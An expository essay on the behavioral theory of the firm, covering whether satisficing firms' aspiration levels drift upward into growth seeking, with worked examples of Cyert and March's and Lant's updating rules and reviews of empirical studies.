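# Aspiration-Level Adaptation: Whether Satisficing Firms Drift into Growth Seeking

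## Satisficing firms and the question of drifting targets

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set level and then stopping, whereas maximizing means choosing the best available option by some measure. The aspiration level is the dividing line a decision maker draws between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. According to the behavioral theory of the firm, a line of organization research developed around the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the 1950s and 1960s, companies satisfice, and their aspiration levels change with experience. This is a problem for anyone who wants an organization to aim at "enough". If the level keeps rising, a firm that began by satisficing may come to behave like a maximizer, or may keep growing long after it has met all its original targets.

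Suppose the owners of a printing shop with six employees tell the manager to cover the wages, replace worn machines and pay them $60,000 a year. In the first year the shop clears $75,000, and the manager must decide what counts as enough next year. She can keep the $60,000 target and treat the rest as a windfall. She can treat $75,000 as normal, in which case a $70,000 year will feel like a failure even though the owners would be content with it. Or she can reason that a shop that made $75,000 without much strain ought to manage $80,000. The owners asked for neither of the higher figures. Upward drift occurs when the target rises in this way year after year and nobody outside the organization has ordered it.

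### Choosing what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his alternatives, can rank every outcome and can compute which choice scores highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations in complex situations, and he proposed a procedure that requires much less computation. The decision maker assigns each outcome a 1 if it is satisfactory and a 0 if it is not, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. When alternatives come up one at a time, he takes the first that meets this test.

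Simon's example was a house sale in which the seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. One can object that $16,000 and $25,000 both pass this test and that any rational seller prefers $25,000. Simon replied, among other things, that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so a seller considering $16,000 has no $25,000 offer to compare it with.

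Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon worked through two middle-game chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Because he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

James March and Simon carried the distinction into organization theory in their book *Organizations* (1958), whose influence is the subject of *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019). They called an option optimal if it is the best by a set of criteria that allows all the options to be compared, and satisfactory if it meets all of a set of minimum criteria. In their example, someone who wants the sharpest needle in a haystack has to search all the hay, while someone who wants a needle sharp enough to sew with can stop at the first one that will do.

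Simon suggested that, over a series of choices, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and left its exact form open. He concluded that a falling level guarantees that the search ends, because some option eventually becomes acceptable, and that a rising level reduces the number of acceptable options until the choice approaches "near-uniqueness". The worry about drift arises because a satisficer whose standard admits only one option will often pick the same one as a maximizer.

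Simon also wrote that decision makers can adjust how many options they consider instead of changing their aspiration level. They can look at more options when they find nothing satisfactory, and fewer when satisfactory options are easy to find. In his account, more persistent decision makers make more of the adjustment this way. So experience can change how widely a firm searches without changing what it considers enough.

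### Where the aspiration level came from

The concept comes from psychology. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced satisficing to the work on aspiration levels by "Lewin and others". Tamara Dembo and Ferdinand Hoppe, who belonged to Kurt Lewin's circle in Berlin around 1930, ran the first experiments. The standard statement is a 1944 chapter by Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears, which Feminist Voices' *Tamara Dembo* describes as one of the foundational studies of social psychology.

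In a typical experiment, the subject performs a task, learns the score, names the score to try for next (the aspiration level), and tries again. The experimenter then observes how the subject reacts to the result. The reaction depends on the attainment discrepancy, which is performance minus aspiration level, so the same score can please one person and disappoint another.

Aspiration levels were hard to measure even in the laboratory. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (1951) sorted the experiments by task, from motor skills and arithmetic to college courses and athletics, and by how subjects indicated their level. Some subjects stated what they would do next time, and others picked a task of a certain difficulty. These methods can give different answers. The manager of the printing shop may forecast $80,000 and still be perfectly satisfied with $72,000. In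 that case, $80,000 was a prediction, and her aspiration level is somewhere below it.

### A firm with several goals

An experimental subject usually has one score to worry about, but a company has many, and the people in it disagree about which of them matters. Richard Cyert and March made this the starting point of *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting* ranks among the most influential management books of all time. In their account, only individuals have goals. The firm is a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers and customers, and its apparent goals result from bargaining among them. Cyert and March worked with five goals: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit.

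Each goal has its own acceptable level. Simon had already stated a rule for such cases, under which an option with payoffs V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on is satisfactory if V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i, where k<sub>i</sub> is the acceptable level for the i-th goal. He intended it partly for group decisions, where each V<sub>i</sub> is one member's payoff. The rule needs no exchange rate between goals, so a coalition can use it even if its members cannot agree on how many late deliveries are worth one percentage point of profit.

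Aspiration levels acceptable to each party may still conflict. Cyert and March argued that firms handle this through sequential attention to goals, dealing with one goal at a time and seldom testing them against each other. A firm under pressure both to smooth production and to satisfy customers does first one and then the other. In the printing shop, the manager speeds up deliveries in the spring because a customer has complained, then in the autumn cuts the overtime that the faster deliveries caused.

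In the coalition picture, a firm with five goals has five aspiration levels, which can move separately. The profit level may stay at $60,000 for a decade while the sales level rises every year. An observer who looked only at profit would miss the drift.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon compared the classical theory of the firm, which assigns all profit to the owners, with a theory of organizational survival he had developed from Chester Barnard's work. In the survival theory, an organization survives as long as it offers its participants enough to keep them, which requires positive profits but not maximum profits. The theory does not specify who gets the profit, so participants can bargain over it where competition is weak. The shop could use its extra $15,000 for higher wages, a better press or a larger payment to the owners, and whoever receives it this year may well count on it next year.

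### The mandate, the firm's own level and the assigned target

A mandate, a goal given to an organization or unit from outside, is rarely specific enough to act on. Simon discovered this in 1934–35 when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's purpose, yet they quarreled constantly over how to divide money between physical maintenance and play supervision. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would achieve in either use. So the public works administrator judged spending by how well it kept up a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator by how well it let children play under adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect a goal with actions, they replace it with a more tangible one, and that knowledge, experience,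 self-interest and "power drives" influence which one they choose.

An instruction to "earn enough" can easily lead to the same substitution. The $60,000 is the mandate. If the manager comes to regard $75,000 as the least the shop should earn, that figure is the shop's aspiration level, and it can rise while the mandate stays the same. If the owners then see the first year's accounts and write $80,000 into the second year's plan, that figure is an assigned target. The owners can withdraw the target with a letter, but not the manager's own sense of what a decent year looks like, which they may not know has changed. An outsider who saw only the budgets could easily mistake one kind of rise for the other.

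In *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, Henrich Greve (2003) drew a related distinction between two uses of performance measures. Managers can use them as a diagnostic tool, comparing results with a level they have formed themselves and looking for solutions when results fall short. Superiors can use them as an incentive, giving bonuses or stock options to managers who reach a given figure. The diagnostic use assumes that managers want to improve the organization but are unsure how, while the incentive use assumes that they know how but won't do it without a reward. Upward drift belongs with the diagnostic use, because the organization forms the drifting level itself.

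General Motors in the 1980s shows that a firm's aspiration level can be far higher than what would seem to be enough. Its share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the largest car maker in the world by a wide margin, and its profits, though lower than before, were still high. Its managers nevertheless felt they were in a crisis. They launched a new brand, Saturn, went into joint production with Toyota and bought stakes in several Asian car makers. Greve's explanation was that the company had dominated the industry since the 1920s, so its managers had come to expect a larger market share than their competitors.

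### Four signs of drift

Results alone are poor evidence that a firm has started to maximize. Simon made the point about demand curves, which generally slope downward, as they would if consumers maximized utility. He quoted the economist Gary Becker, hardly an opponent of the classical theory, to show that many other decision rules produce the same slope, because a price change alters what people can afford however they choose. To tell satisficing from maximizing, one has to look at how people decide. For a firm under suspicion of drift there are four things to look for:

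1. The aspiration level rises after the firm has met it.
2. Search continues after success.
3. Choices converge on the best available option.
4. Size or resources keep expanding.

They often turn up together, but any of them can occur without the rest.

When the manager of the printing shop raises her standard from $60,000 to $75,000 because the shop now earns $75,000, only her aspiration level changes. She looks for no new customers, hires nobody, and keeps the first arrangement that brings in the money. Simon's house seller likewise raises his acceptance price when he receives good offers, but still sells to the first buyer who meets it.

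A firm may keep searching after it meets its target for reasons unrelated to its aspiration level. A company's research department looks for new products in good years and bad, and a firm with money to spare may let its staff experiment. If the firm would have been content without the discoveries, its aspiration level has not changed.

A firm may end up with the best option only because it had few to choose from. When only one supplier can deliver the right paper on time, a satisficer and a maximizer will both buy from it. A fixed aspiration level can also happen to be so high that only one option meets it. Conversely, a firm may raise its level several times and never come near the best option, because mediocre options kept meeting the level and nobody looked further.

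Expansion can conflict with maximizing profit, although it is the sign most easily mistaken for it. A firm that maximizes profit stops adding plant when the next machine would cost more than it brings in, and some firms reach that point early. A growth-seeking firm, which keeps enlarging its sales, capacity, budget or scope after meeting earlier targets, can expand well beyond that point. General Motors announced its factory automation program in 1979, before its loss of market share had become a palpable problem, and kept to it when falling sales might have suggested that it would lead to excess capacity. The program eventually cost $40 billion. A shortfall cannot have prompted it, and Greve distinguished it from the changes that followed the decline.

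Managers may also have personal reasons to prefer a larger firm. Simon noted that the average pay of top executives grows with the logarithm of company size, and he attributed this to a customary ratio between a manager's salary and those of his immediate subordinates. If that is right, adding a layer to the hierarchy raises pay at the top, whatever the profit target is.

### Does "enough" turn into "more"?

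The argument for drift is that a firm's aspiration level rises when the firm meets it. Last year's result then no longer satisfies the managers, so they look for something better, and when they find it the level rises again. Simon held that aspirations do rise in a benign environment that provides many good alternatives. He also granted that in long-run equilibrium, choice with adapting levels "might even be" equivalent to optimal choice, once the costs of search are taken into account. In the earlier paper, he had thought that upward and downward adjustments probably differ. If levels rise more easily than they fall, a firm with mixed results will still see its level ratchet upward.

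This concession is weaker than it may appear. Simon himself wrote "might", and he was referring to the best choice net of search costs, which implies nothing about endless growth. He also thought the equivalence mattered less than a satisficer's ability to choose with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information.

Those who think that satisficing survives adaptation point out that aspiration levels move in both directions. The levels fall in a harsh environment, and a firm whose level follows its results down as well as up has no built-in tendency to want more. They can also cite Greve, who described organizations as trying to reach a goal they currently miss without seeking, "in the short run at least", to go beyond it. Successful firms sometimes behave this way. In the late 1980s Apple kept its prices high and refused to license its operating system, and profits were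 so good that management did not consider the long-term consequences. Apple began to fight for market share only after its performance had fallen.

Greve (2003) conceded that there are enough organizations to find cases supporting almost any theory, and relied on broader samples, including his own analysis of Japanese shipbuilding. He reported that high-performing organizations quickly reduce their rates of change, while low-performing ones raise theirs only slowly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms keep pushing ahead after every success.

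This is good evidence that search declines after success, but it does not show what happens to the aspiration level in the meantime. The manager of the printing shop may stop looking for customers once she reaches $75,000, as the theory predicts, and still start looking again the following year because the shop has earned only $70,000, even though that is $10,000 more than the owners asked for. Whether such episodes produce a lasting rise depends on how the firm uses past results to set the next level. If the level is only an average of past results, it cannot exceed the best of them, so it can rise further only if results improve or the rule adds something to the average.

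## How an aspiration level moves after success and failure

Cyert and March expressed the movement of an aspiration level in one line of algebra. A firm forms its new level from its old level, its own last result and the last result of comparable firms:

A<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>A<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>P<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>C<sub>t−1</sub>

A<sub>t</sub> is the aspiration level for the next period, and A<sub>t−1</sub> is the level for the period that has just ended. P<sub>t−1</sub> is the firm's performance in the period just ended, and C<sub>t−1</sub> is the performance of comparable firms in the same period. The weights a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>3</sub> lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the new level is a weighted average.

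Luo and Shinkle (2024) explain why timing matters in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*. A firm chooses its aspiration level A<sub>t</sub> at the end of period t−1, when it has just seen its own results (P<sub>t−1</sub>) and those of its peers (C<sub>t−1</sub>). It chose A<sub>t−1</sub> one period earlier, before those results existed. A<sub>t−1</sub> therefore reflects the experience of all earlier periods, while P<sub>t−1</sub> and C<sub>t−1</sub> reflect only the latest one.

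Luo and Shinkle interpret each weight as the amount of attention the firm pays to that number. Suppose the manager of the printing shop used the owners' $60,000 as her own standard last year, the shop earned $75,000, and similar shops nearby earned $80,000. Her new standard depends heavily on the weights:

| What she attends to most | a<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>2</sub> | a<sub>3</sub> | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
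| Her old standard | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $61,750 |
| The shop's last result | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | $74,500 |
| The other shops | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | $78,750 |
| A mixture | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | $68,500 |

If a<sub>1</sub> is large, neither a good year nor a bad one moves her standard much. If a<sub>2</sub> is large, her standard almost immediately matches what she earned last year. If a<sub>3</sub> is large, her standard depends heavily on what her competitors earn, and in the table this raises it above anything her own shop has ever earned. If she had ignored the other shops, her standard could not have risen above $75,000.

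The old level is itself an average of still older results. If the firm makes no comparisons (a<sub>3</sub> = 0), repeated substitution turns the rule into

A<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>P<sub>t−2</sub> + a<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>P<sub>t−3</sub> + …)

With a<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, last year's result counts for 50% of the new level, the year before's for 25% and the year before that's for 12.5%. With a<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the shares are 10%, 9% and 8.1%, and results from a decade ago still matter. Greve (2002) described the two cases as quickly and slowly adjusting levels. A one-year windfall of $20,000 raises the next level by $10,000 in the quick case and by $2,000 in the slow one.

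In his book on performance feedback, Greve listed three origins of aspiration levels: learning from one's own performance, learning from the performance of others, and adopting the aspirations of others directly. The formula's three terms do not cover the last of these, as when a manager copies the target in a competitor's business plan.

### The attainment-discrepancy form and its constant

Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, tested a version of the rule built on the psychologists' attainment discrepancy:

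A<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>A<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>t−1</sub> − A<sub>t−1</sub>)

The term in parentheses is the discrepancy, which is positive after success and negative after failure. The weight β<sub>1</sub> is the part of the old level that carries over, and β<sub>2</sub> is the share of the discrepancy that the firm adds to its level. A β<sub>2</sub> of 0.1 means the firm closes a tenth of the gap each period, and a β<sub>2</sub> of 1 means it adopts its last result as its new standard. The constant β<sub>0</sub> is an amount the firm adds every period regardless of its results, and it represents optimism if positive and caution if negative.

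When β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and β<sub>0</sub> = 0, this is the Cyert and March rule without the comparison term, with a<sub>1</sub> = 1 − β<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>. The main addition is the constant β<sub>0</sub>, which can completely change the outcome.

In this example, a firm achieves exactly 120 every period. Its aspiration level starts at 100. Each period, the old level carries over in full (β<sub>1</sub> = 1) and rises by half the gap between it and 120 (β<sub>2</sub> = 0.5).

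| | Level with no constant | Level with a constant of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After one period | 110 | 115 |
| After two | 115 | 122.5 |
| After three | 117.5 | 126.25 |
| After four | 118.75 | 128.125 |
| Settles at | 120 | 130 |

Without the constant, each rise is half the size of the one before and the level settles at 120, so the firm ends up regarding its results as enough. With the constant, the level passes 120 in the second period and settles at 130, which the firm has never achieved. A result of 120 counts as a success in the first two periods and as a failure in every later one, although the firm's performance has not changed.

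The aspiration level stops moving when the constant and the correction cancel out, so that β<sub>0</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>(A − P), which gives A = P + β<sub>0</sub>/β<sub>2</sub>. Here that is 120 + 5/0.5 = 130. Without the constant, the level would settle at the firm's performance, but a positive constant keeps it β<sub>0</sub>/β<sub>2</sub> higher, so the firm is permanently dissatisfied.

As long as performance stays at 120, the aspiration level eventually stops rising under both versions of the rule, even for the optimistic firm. But a firm that keeps missing its aspiration level will try to do better, and if it succeeds, the level where its aspiration settles rises too.

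Because the constant is divided by β<sub>2</sub>, a firm that responds less to its results ends up with an aspiration level further above them. With the same constant of 5, a firm that closes only a tenth of the gap each period settles at 170, while one that closes the whole gap at once settles at 125. The slower firm adds 5 every period and takes very little back. A slow-moving level usually protects against drift, but with a positive constant it makes the eventual overshoot larger.

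Whether the firm is dissatisfied also depends on how its results are changing. If performance rises by g each period for outside reasons, such as a growing market, the discrepancy settles at (g − β<sub>0</sub>)/β<sub>2</sub>. A firm that closes half the gap each period and improves by 10 stays 20 above its aspiration level with a constant of zero, and 10 above with a constant of 5. It would fall short only with a constant above 10. In a declining market, even a firm with a constant of zero falls short year after year, because its aspiration level lags behind its falling results. Persistent dissatisfaction in a real firm therefore doesn't prove that it has a positive constant.

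### Two ways of rising more than falling

Without a constant, the rule moves the aspiration level by the same amount after a success as after a failure of equal size. If β<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, beating the level by 20 raises it by 10, and missing it by 20 lowers it by 10. Adding a constant of 5 changes these figures to a rise of 15 and a fall of 5. The level then rises even after a failure if the shortfall is smaller than 10, because the constant exceeds the downward correction. For example, missing the level by 6 raises it by 2.

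A firm could also close a larger share of the gap after success than after failure. Suppose its results alternate between 130 and 110. If it closes half the gap in both directions, its aspiration level ends up moving between about 117 and 123, around the average result of 120. If it closes half the gap after a good year but only a tenth after a bad one, the level ends up between about 126 and 128, so the firm regards its average result as a failure.

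With this ratchet, a firm closes only part of the gap after a success, so its level never moves past the result it has just achieved. In the example, the level stays below 130 however many years pass. The constant is an upward push in the strict sense, because it can set the level above the best result so far. Over a few periods the two can look the same, since in both cases the level rises after successes and hardly falls after failures.

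### Teams in a marketing simulation

Testing any of this requires a record of what firms actually aimed at, and such records are rare. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, an undated working paper from the University of California, Irvine, observe that most researchers instead calculate the aspiration level from past performance and industry averages. In his study of shipbuilders' research spending, for instance, Greve tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that best explained the firms' behavior, which gave a weight of 0.8 to the industry's performance. This method finds the level that would account for the spending if the theory is right, but it cannot test the updating rule because it assumes that rule when calculating the level.

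Luo and Shinkle found only eight published works that had used direct measures of aspiration levels, a count that excludes Lant's simulation. Lant had studied groups acting as the top management teams of simulated companies in Markstrat, a marketing simulation, so she could observe both the levels the teams set and the results they then achieved. She compared the attainment-discrepancy model with rival accounts of how the levels formed.

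The attainment-discrepancy model gave the most robust description, and Lant also found that the teams had an optimistic bias.

An optimistic bias appears in the equation as a positive constant, which is why her study is the main support for the possibility of permanent dissatisfaction. But a positive constant does not guarantee permanent dissatisfaction, because it must first make up for any part of the old level that fades. In the worked example, the old level carried over in full. If only 90% of it carries over, with half the gap closed as before and performance still at 120, the level settles at (β<sub>0</sub> + 60)/0.6. A constant of 12 then brings the level to 120, and any smaller constant leaves it below the firm's performance. Whether a given team would end up dissatisfied therefore depends on all three coefficients.

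A team in a business game can also aim high at little risk, because nobody loses a job or a pension over a missed sales target. Lant's result shows that people can update their standards optimistically, but it is weaker evidence of how optimistic the updates would be in a company whose managers have to explain every shortfall.

### Branches of a bank

Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, used data from the branches of a large bank to compare the sales each branch planned for with the sales it made. As in the earlier controlled studies, the previous aspiration level and the attainment discrepancy both had significant positive effects on the current level. According to Sinha and colleagues, the previous level had the greatest influence. This suggests that aspirations adjust slowly, and that last year's target is the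 best guide to this year's.

Mezias and colleagues also added a comparison term, the difference between a branch's performance and that of comparable units:

A<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>A<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>t−1</sub> − A<sub>t−1</sub>) + β<sub>3</sub>(P<sub>t−1</sub> − C<sub>t−1</sub>)

They predicted a negative β<sub>3</sub> and found one. They reasoned that decision makers expect units in the same comparison group to perform at similar levels and try to reduce the differences between them.

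The negative β<sub>3</sub> means that comparison moves a branch's level toward its peers' result, just as a positive a<sub>3</sub> does in the Cyert and March rule. The sign is negative only because the term subtracts the peers' result from the branch's own. If β<sub>3</sub> were −0.1, for example, a branch that sells 120 while its peers sell 100 would get a level 2 points lower than if its peers had also sold 120. A branch that sells 80 while its peers sell 100 would get a level 2 points higher than if they had also sold 80. Comparison with peers therefore slowed the rise in targets for the most successful branches.

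The study is more convincing than a game in that it observed real targets in a working organization, but its results are harder to interpret. A branch's sales target is part of a plan that superiors also read, and a regional manager would plausibly try to even out performance among branches. Some of the movement may therefore reflect how targets were assigned, rather than changes in what the branch's own staff would have regarded as satisfactory. Because the branches all belonged to one company, the study also cannot show whether another company's targets would follow the same pattern.

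### The Cyert and March equation put to the test

Sinha and colleagues estimated the original equation using targets that decision makers had set themselves, and compared it with three other commonly used models. Their subjects were first-year MBA students at two universities, randomly assigned to teams of three to five. Each team had two hours to run a battery manufacturer for up to eight simulated years in a Harvard simulation called Back Bay Battery. The company sold an established kind of battery and could invest in a newer technology that might displace it. Every year the team set sales targets for both products. All the companies started with the same history and competed against the software, so no team's result depended on another's.

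The data covered 376 simulated firms, some of them run by teams on their second attempt. The analysis used the 336 that lasted at least three years, which gave 1,457 yearly observations. With the two products added together, the estimates for the Cyert and March equation were as follows:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous target | −0.213 | 0.059 | < 0.001 |
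| Previous sales | 1.313 | 0.509 | 0.010 |
| Comparison | −0.320 | 0.444 | 0.472 |

Cyert and March's weights should all be positive and add up to 1. Here the weight on the old target was negative, the comparison had no detectable effect, and the three weights added up to 0.78, significantly different from 1 (p = 0.001). Among teams with the same sales, those that had set higher targets the year before tended to set lower targets next.

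The old level had a negative effect here but a positive one in the bank study, mostly because the two studies wrote their equations differently. In the discrepancy form, the old level appears twice, once by itself and once inside the gap. Rewriting the battery teams' coefficients in that form gives a weight of 1.313 on the gap and 1.313 − 0.213 = 1.10 on the old level. Both are positive, as they were for the bank branches. The teams did overreact, though, because a firm that tracks its results closes at most the whole gap, and a weight above 1 means adjusting by more than that.

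The rules of the game probably made teams cautious. The software bankrupted a firm after one extreme shortfall against its target or after repeated small ones, so a team that had aimed too high and survived had good reason to aim low the next time. Sinha and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they report that teams tended to lower their targets over time. Targets were also cautious on average, with a mean of 21.87 million, about 5% below the mean of 22.93 million for the previous year's sales.

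The weights add up to 0.78, and a total below 1 would pull the level below the firm's results if the equation had no constant. But Sinha and colleagues gave each firm and each year its own constant, as is usual with such data, and these constants can offset that pull or more than offset it. The test is evidence against the assumption that the new level is a simple weighted average, but it doesn't establish where any team's target would have settled.

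Other features of the design also limit the conclusions:

- The target was a declaration with consequences. Teams could spend no more than 3% of their target on research, so a higher target bought a larger research budget, while the threat of bankruptcy encouraged a lower one. Either motive could separate the target from the team's real aspiration level.
- Firms that went bankrupt early dropped out of the data. Since missing a target was one cause of bankruptcy, the sample probably contains too few of the most optimistic teams.
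- The simulation gave no sales figures for individual competitors. The comparison term was the firm's own sales multiplied by the growth of the market, so it moved closely with the previous-sales term and the regression had trouble separating the two. The large standard errors on both fit this explanation.

A team's old target may reflect habits that also shape its new one, so Sinha and colleagues estimated the old target from prices and sales two years earlier. Those earlier figures only narrowly passed a standard test of their suitability (Hansen J test, p = 0.079), which is another reason to be cautious about the exact coefficients.

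Two of the rival models fitted slightly better than the original equation. One uses a single weighted average of the firm's own history and the industry reference, and the other, which fitted best, keeps them separate. Both allow a different response when performance is above the reference point. The original equation explained 79.0% of the variation in targets and the best model 79.4%. The more flexible models also had a better score on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters (6,307 for the best against 6,329 for the original, where lower is better). The "social" reference appeared to dominate in the best model, but this is poor evidence that the teams were imitating competitors, because that reference was again the team's own sales scaled by market growth.

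### Do levels rise as readily as they fall?

The battery study comes closest to measuring directly how targets move after success and failure. In the weighted-average model, a team's new target rose by 0.846 units for each unit of its reference point when performance had fallen short of that point, and by a further 0.037 when performance had exceeded it (p = 0.002). For a reference point of 20 million, the difference is about 740,000 units, or roughly 4% of the target. Success was therefore associated with somewhat higher targets than failure, even after controlling for the reference point. In the best-fitting model, the corresponding differences were smaller and statistically weaker. Neither model includes the team's previous target, so the estimates don't show how fast targets rose after success or fell after failure.

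The discrepancy form cannot show whether levels rise faster than they fall either, because it has a single β<sub>2</sub> for gaps of both signs. An estimate of that weight shows that levels follow results, but it would blend different upward and downward speeds into one number. Sinha and colleagues note that Washburn and Bromiley, who studied a car maker's plans and results in 2012, found that different factors influenced targets depending on whether performance had been above or below them. This suggests that one weight for both directions may be too simple, but it does not establish a general ratchet.

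Evidence that aspiration levels fall after failure is fairly strong. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, ran two experiments with a business simulation, assigning some participants moderate goals and others stretch goals that very few could reach. Many of those with stretch goals abandoned them and set themselves lower ones, and some who faced bankruptcy aimed only to survive. An assigned target far above the firm's results evidently doesn't keep the aspiration level high for long, though a level that people raised themselves after a run of successes might be harder to give up.

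Findings conflict on whether there is an upward push at all. Keum and Ryan (2023) collected them in *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue*. Cyert and March conjectured that the aspiration level exceeds achievement by a small amount, although their equation has no term that produces this. In 1991, Bromiley set the target of a firm that outperforms its industry at 1.05 times its last result. With performance fixed at 120, that gives a level of 126, so his firm too is always slightly dissatisfied. A study of American public companies from 1970 to 1989 found that managers aimed for returns above the industry median, but a study of large European and American firms from 1992 to 1997 rejected upward striving. According to Keum and Ryan, neither the bank branches in Mezias and colleagues' study nor the car dealers in Washburn and Bromiley's showed any sign of it.

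Differences in the consequences of missing a target could explain much of this. Keum and Ryan point out that companies that fall short of their stated goals risk a drop in their share price, closer supervision by the board and the dismissal of the chief executive, so managers have good reason to promise less than they expect to deliver. The battery teams, who faced bankruptcy, set their targets below their previous sales, while Lant's teams, who were playing a game, were optimistic. With so few studies, this is only a plausible pattern, and the companies that announced cautious targets may also have been privately optimistic. A manager who announces a target of $70,000 to avoid embarrassment can still be disappointed by anything below $80,000, but a study of announced targets would record her as cautious.

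The weights may change with circumstances. Luo and Shinkle examined the sales targets in executive pay arrangements at American public companies from 2006 to 2016. In environments with plenty of resources and opportunities, firms gave more weight to their past targets and their peers' results, and less to their own latest performance. In unstable environments, they gave more weight to their own and their peers' recent results, and less to past targets. These targets were assigned to executives and tied to their pay, so they may not match what the executives privately regarded as enough. If aspiration levels behave in the same way, a firm in a booming industry is more likely to raise its standard because its competitors outperformed it than because it had a good year itself.

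## How a firm acts on the gap between target and result

A manager who sees results fall short of the firm's aspiration level usually tries to close the gap. Her actions change next year's result, which then helps set the following year's level. Researchers call this comparison of results with the level, and the behavior that follows, performance feedback. Whether the level keeps rising depends on that behavior as much as on the weights in the rule that updates the level.

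### Search after a shortfall

Cyert and March called the response to a shortfall problemistic search. A firm looks for a solution because its performance has fallen below the aspiration level, and it stops when it finds one. Cyert and March expected people to look first near the symptom of the problem and near their current practices, and to go further only if that fails.

Suppose the manager of the printing shop now regards $75,000 as satisfactory and the shop earns $66,000. The accounts show that wedding invitations sold badly, so she starts with their price and design. If she expects a cheaper paper to bring the shop back to $75,000, she switches to it and stops looking, even though a contract with the local hospital might have brought in far more. If changing the invitations doesn't help, she looks at other products, then at suppliers and opening hours, and eventually at spending that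 nobody in the shop will defend, such as training. If all of this fails, she gradually lowers her standard in response to the bad results until the shop meets it again.

General Motors also searched near the symptom. Greve notes that the company's Saturn brand and Asian alliances concentrated on small cars, where its loss of market share was especially large. Nichia Chemical, a small Japanese company, searched much further from the symptom. After established competitors had beaten it in one semiconductor market after another, it began research in 1988 on blue light-emitting diodes, which had frustrated much larger firms, and became the first company to commercialize them. Greve points out that people call such a search a turnaround if it succeeds and floundering if it fails, although both start the same way.

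Finding a possible solution and acting on it are separate steps. Greve (2003) argued in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* that low performance makes a firm spend more on research, which produces ideas, and makes managers more willing to risk launching them. A firm that is doing well may have many inventions that its managers see no reason to risk launching.

A firm can also keep its aspiration level unchanged and consider more options, as Simon suggested. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, Wall (2021) simulated managers who adjust both their aspiration level and the maximum number of options they examine. Each manager makes some of the organization's yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. When Wall increased this interdependence, aspiration levels oscillated, sometimes into negative values,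 and search became intense and potentially destabilizing. So an aspiration level that can fall does not guarantee stability, at least where one manager's solution can easily become another's problem.

### Slack and search after success

A firm performing above its aspiration level has no reason for problemistic search. Its managers may still have ideas for improving it, but Greve argues that, with something to lose and no shortfall to make up, they find a given risk less appealing than the managers of a struggling firm do.

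Success also leaves the firm with slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep its members and meet its present targets, such as cash, idle machines or employees' spare time. Daniel Levinthal and March included slack in a 1981 model of organizational search because a firm with a surplus can run experiments that no current problem requires. This slack search needs much less justification than problemistic search, because nobody has to show that an experiment will repair this year's results and the firm can absorb the loss if it fails.

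In a good year, the manager of the printing shop might let an employee spend his Fridays trying to print on fabric. She is content with the shop's profit and has set no target for the experiment. If fabric printing adds $10,000 a year, her aspiration level will start to rise toward the new result. A satisfied firm can therefore raise its aspiration level without intending to.

Greve found both effects among shipbuilders. High performance reduced research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) and innovation launches, as Greve had predicted, while high slack increased research intensity. Both effects act on a prosperous shipyard, so its research budget can rise or fall. The slack effect probably matters more after a long run of good years, because a single good year may satisfy managers without leaving much of a surplus.

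### The survival point

In 1992, March and Zur Shapira argued that managers pay attention not only to the target but also to a survival point, the lowest performance at which they believe the firm can continue. How much risk managers take then depends on which of the two they are thinking about.

A manager who thinks about the aspiration level takes more risk as the shortfall grows, because small improvements will no longer close it. If she thinks about the survival point, she takes less risk as she gets closer to it, because one bad gamble could put the firm out of business. Suppose the printing shop needs $30,000 a year to pay its lease and its bank loan. At $65,000, the manager is probably thinking about the $10,000 she needs to get back to her $75,000 target, and she may try a new line of business. At $35,000, she might stake everything on a large new press to reach the target, or she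 might cancel every purchase to make sure she can pay the lease.

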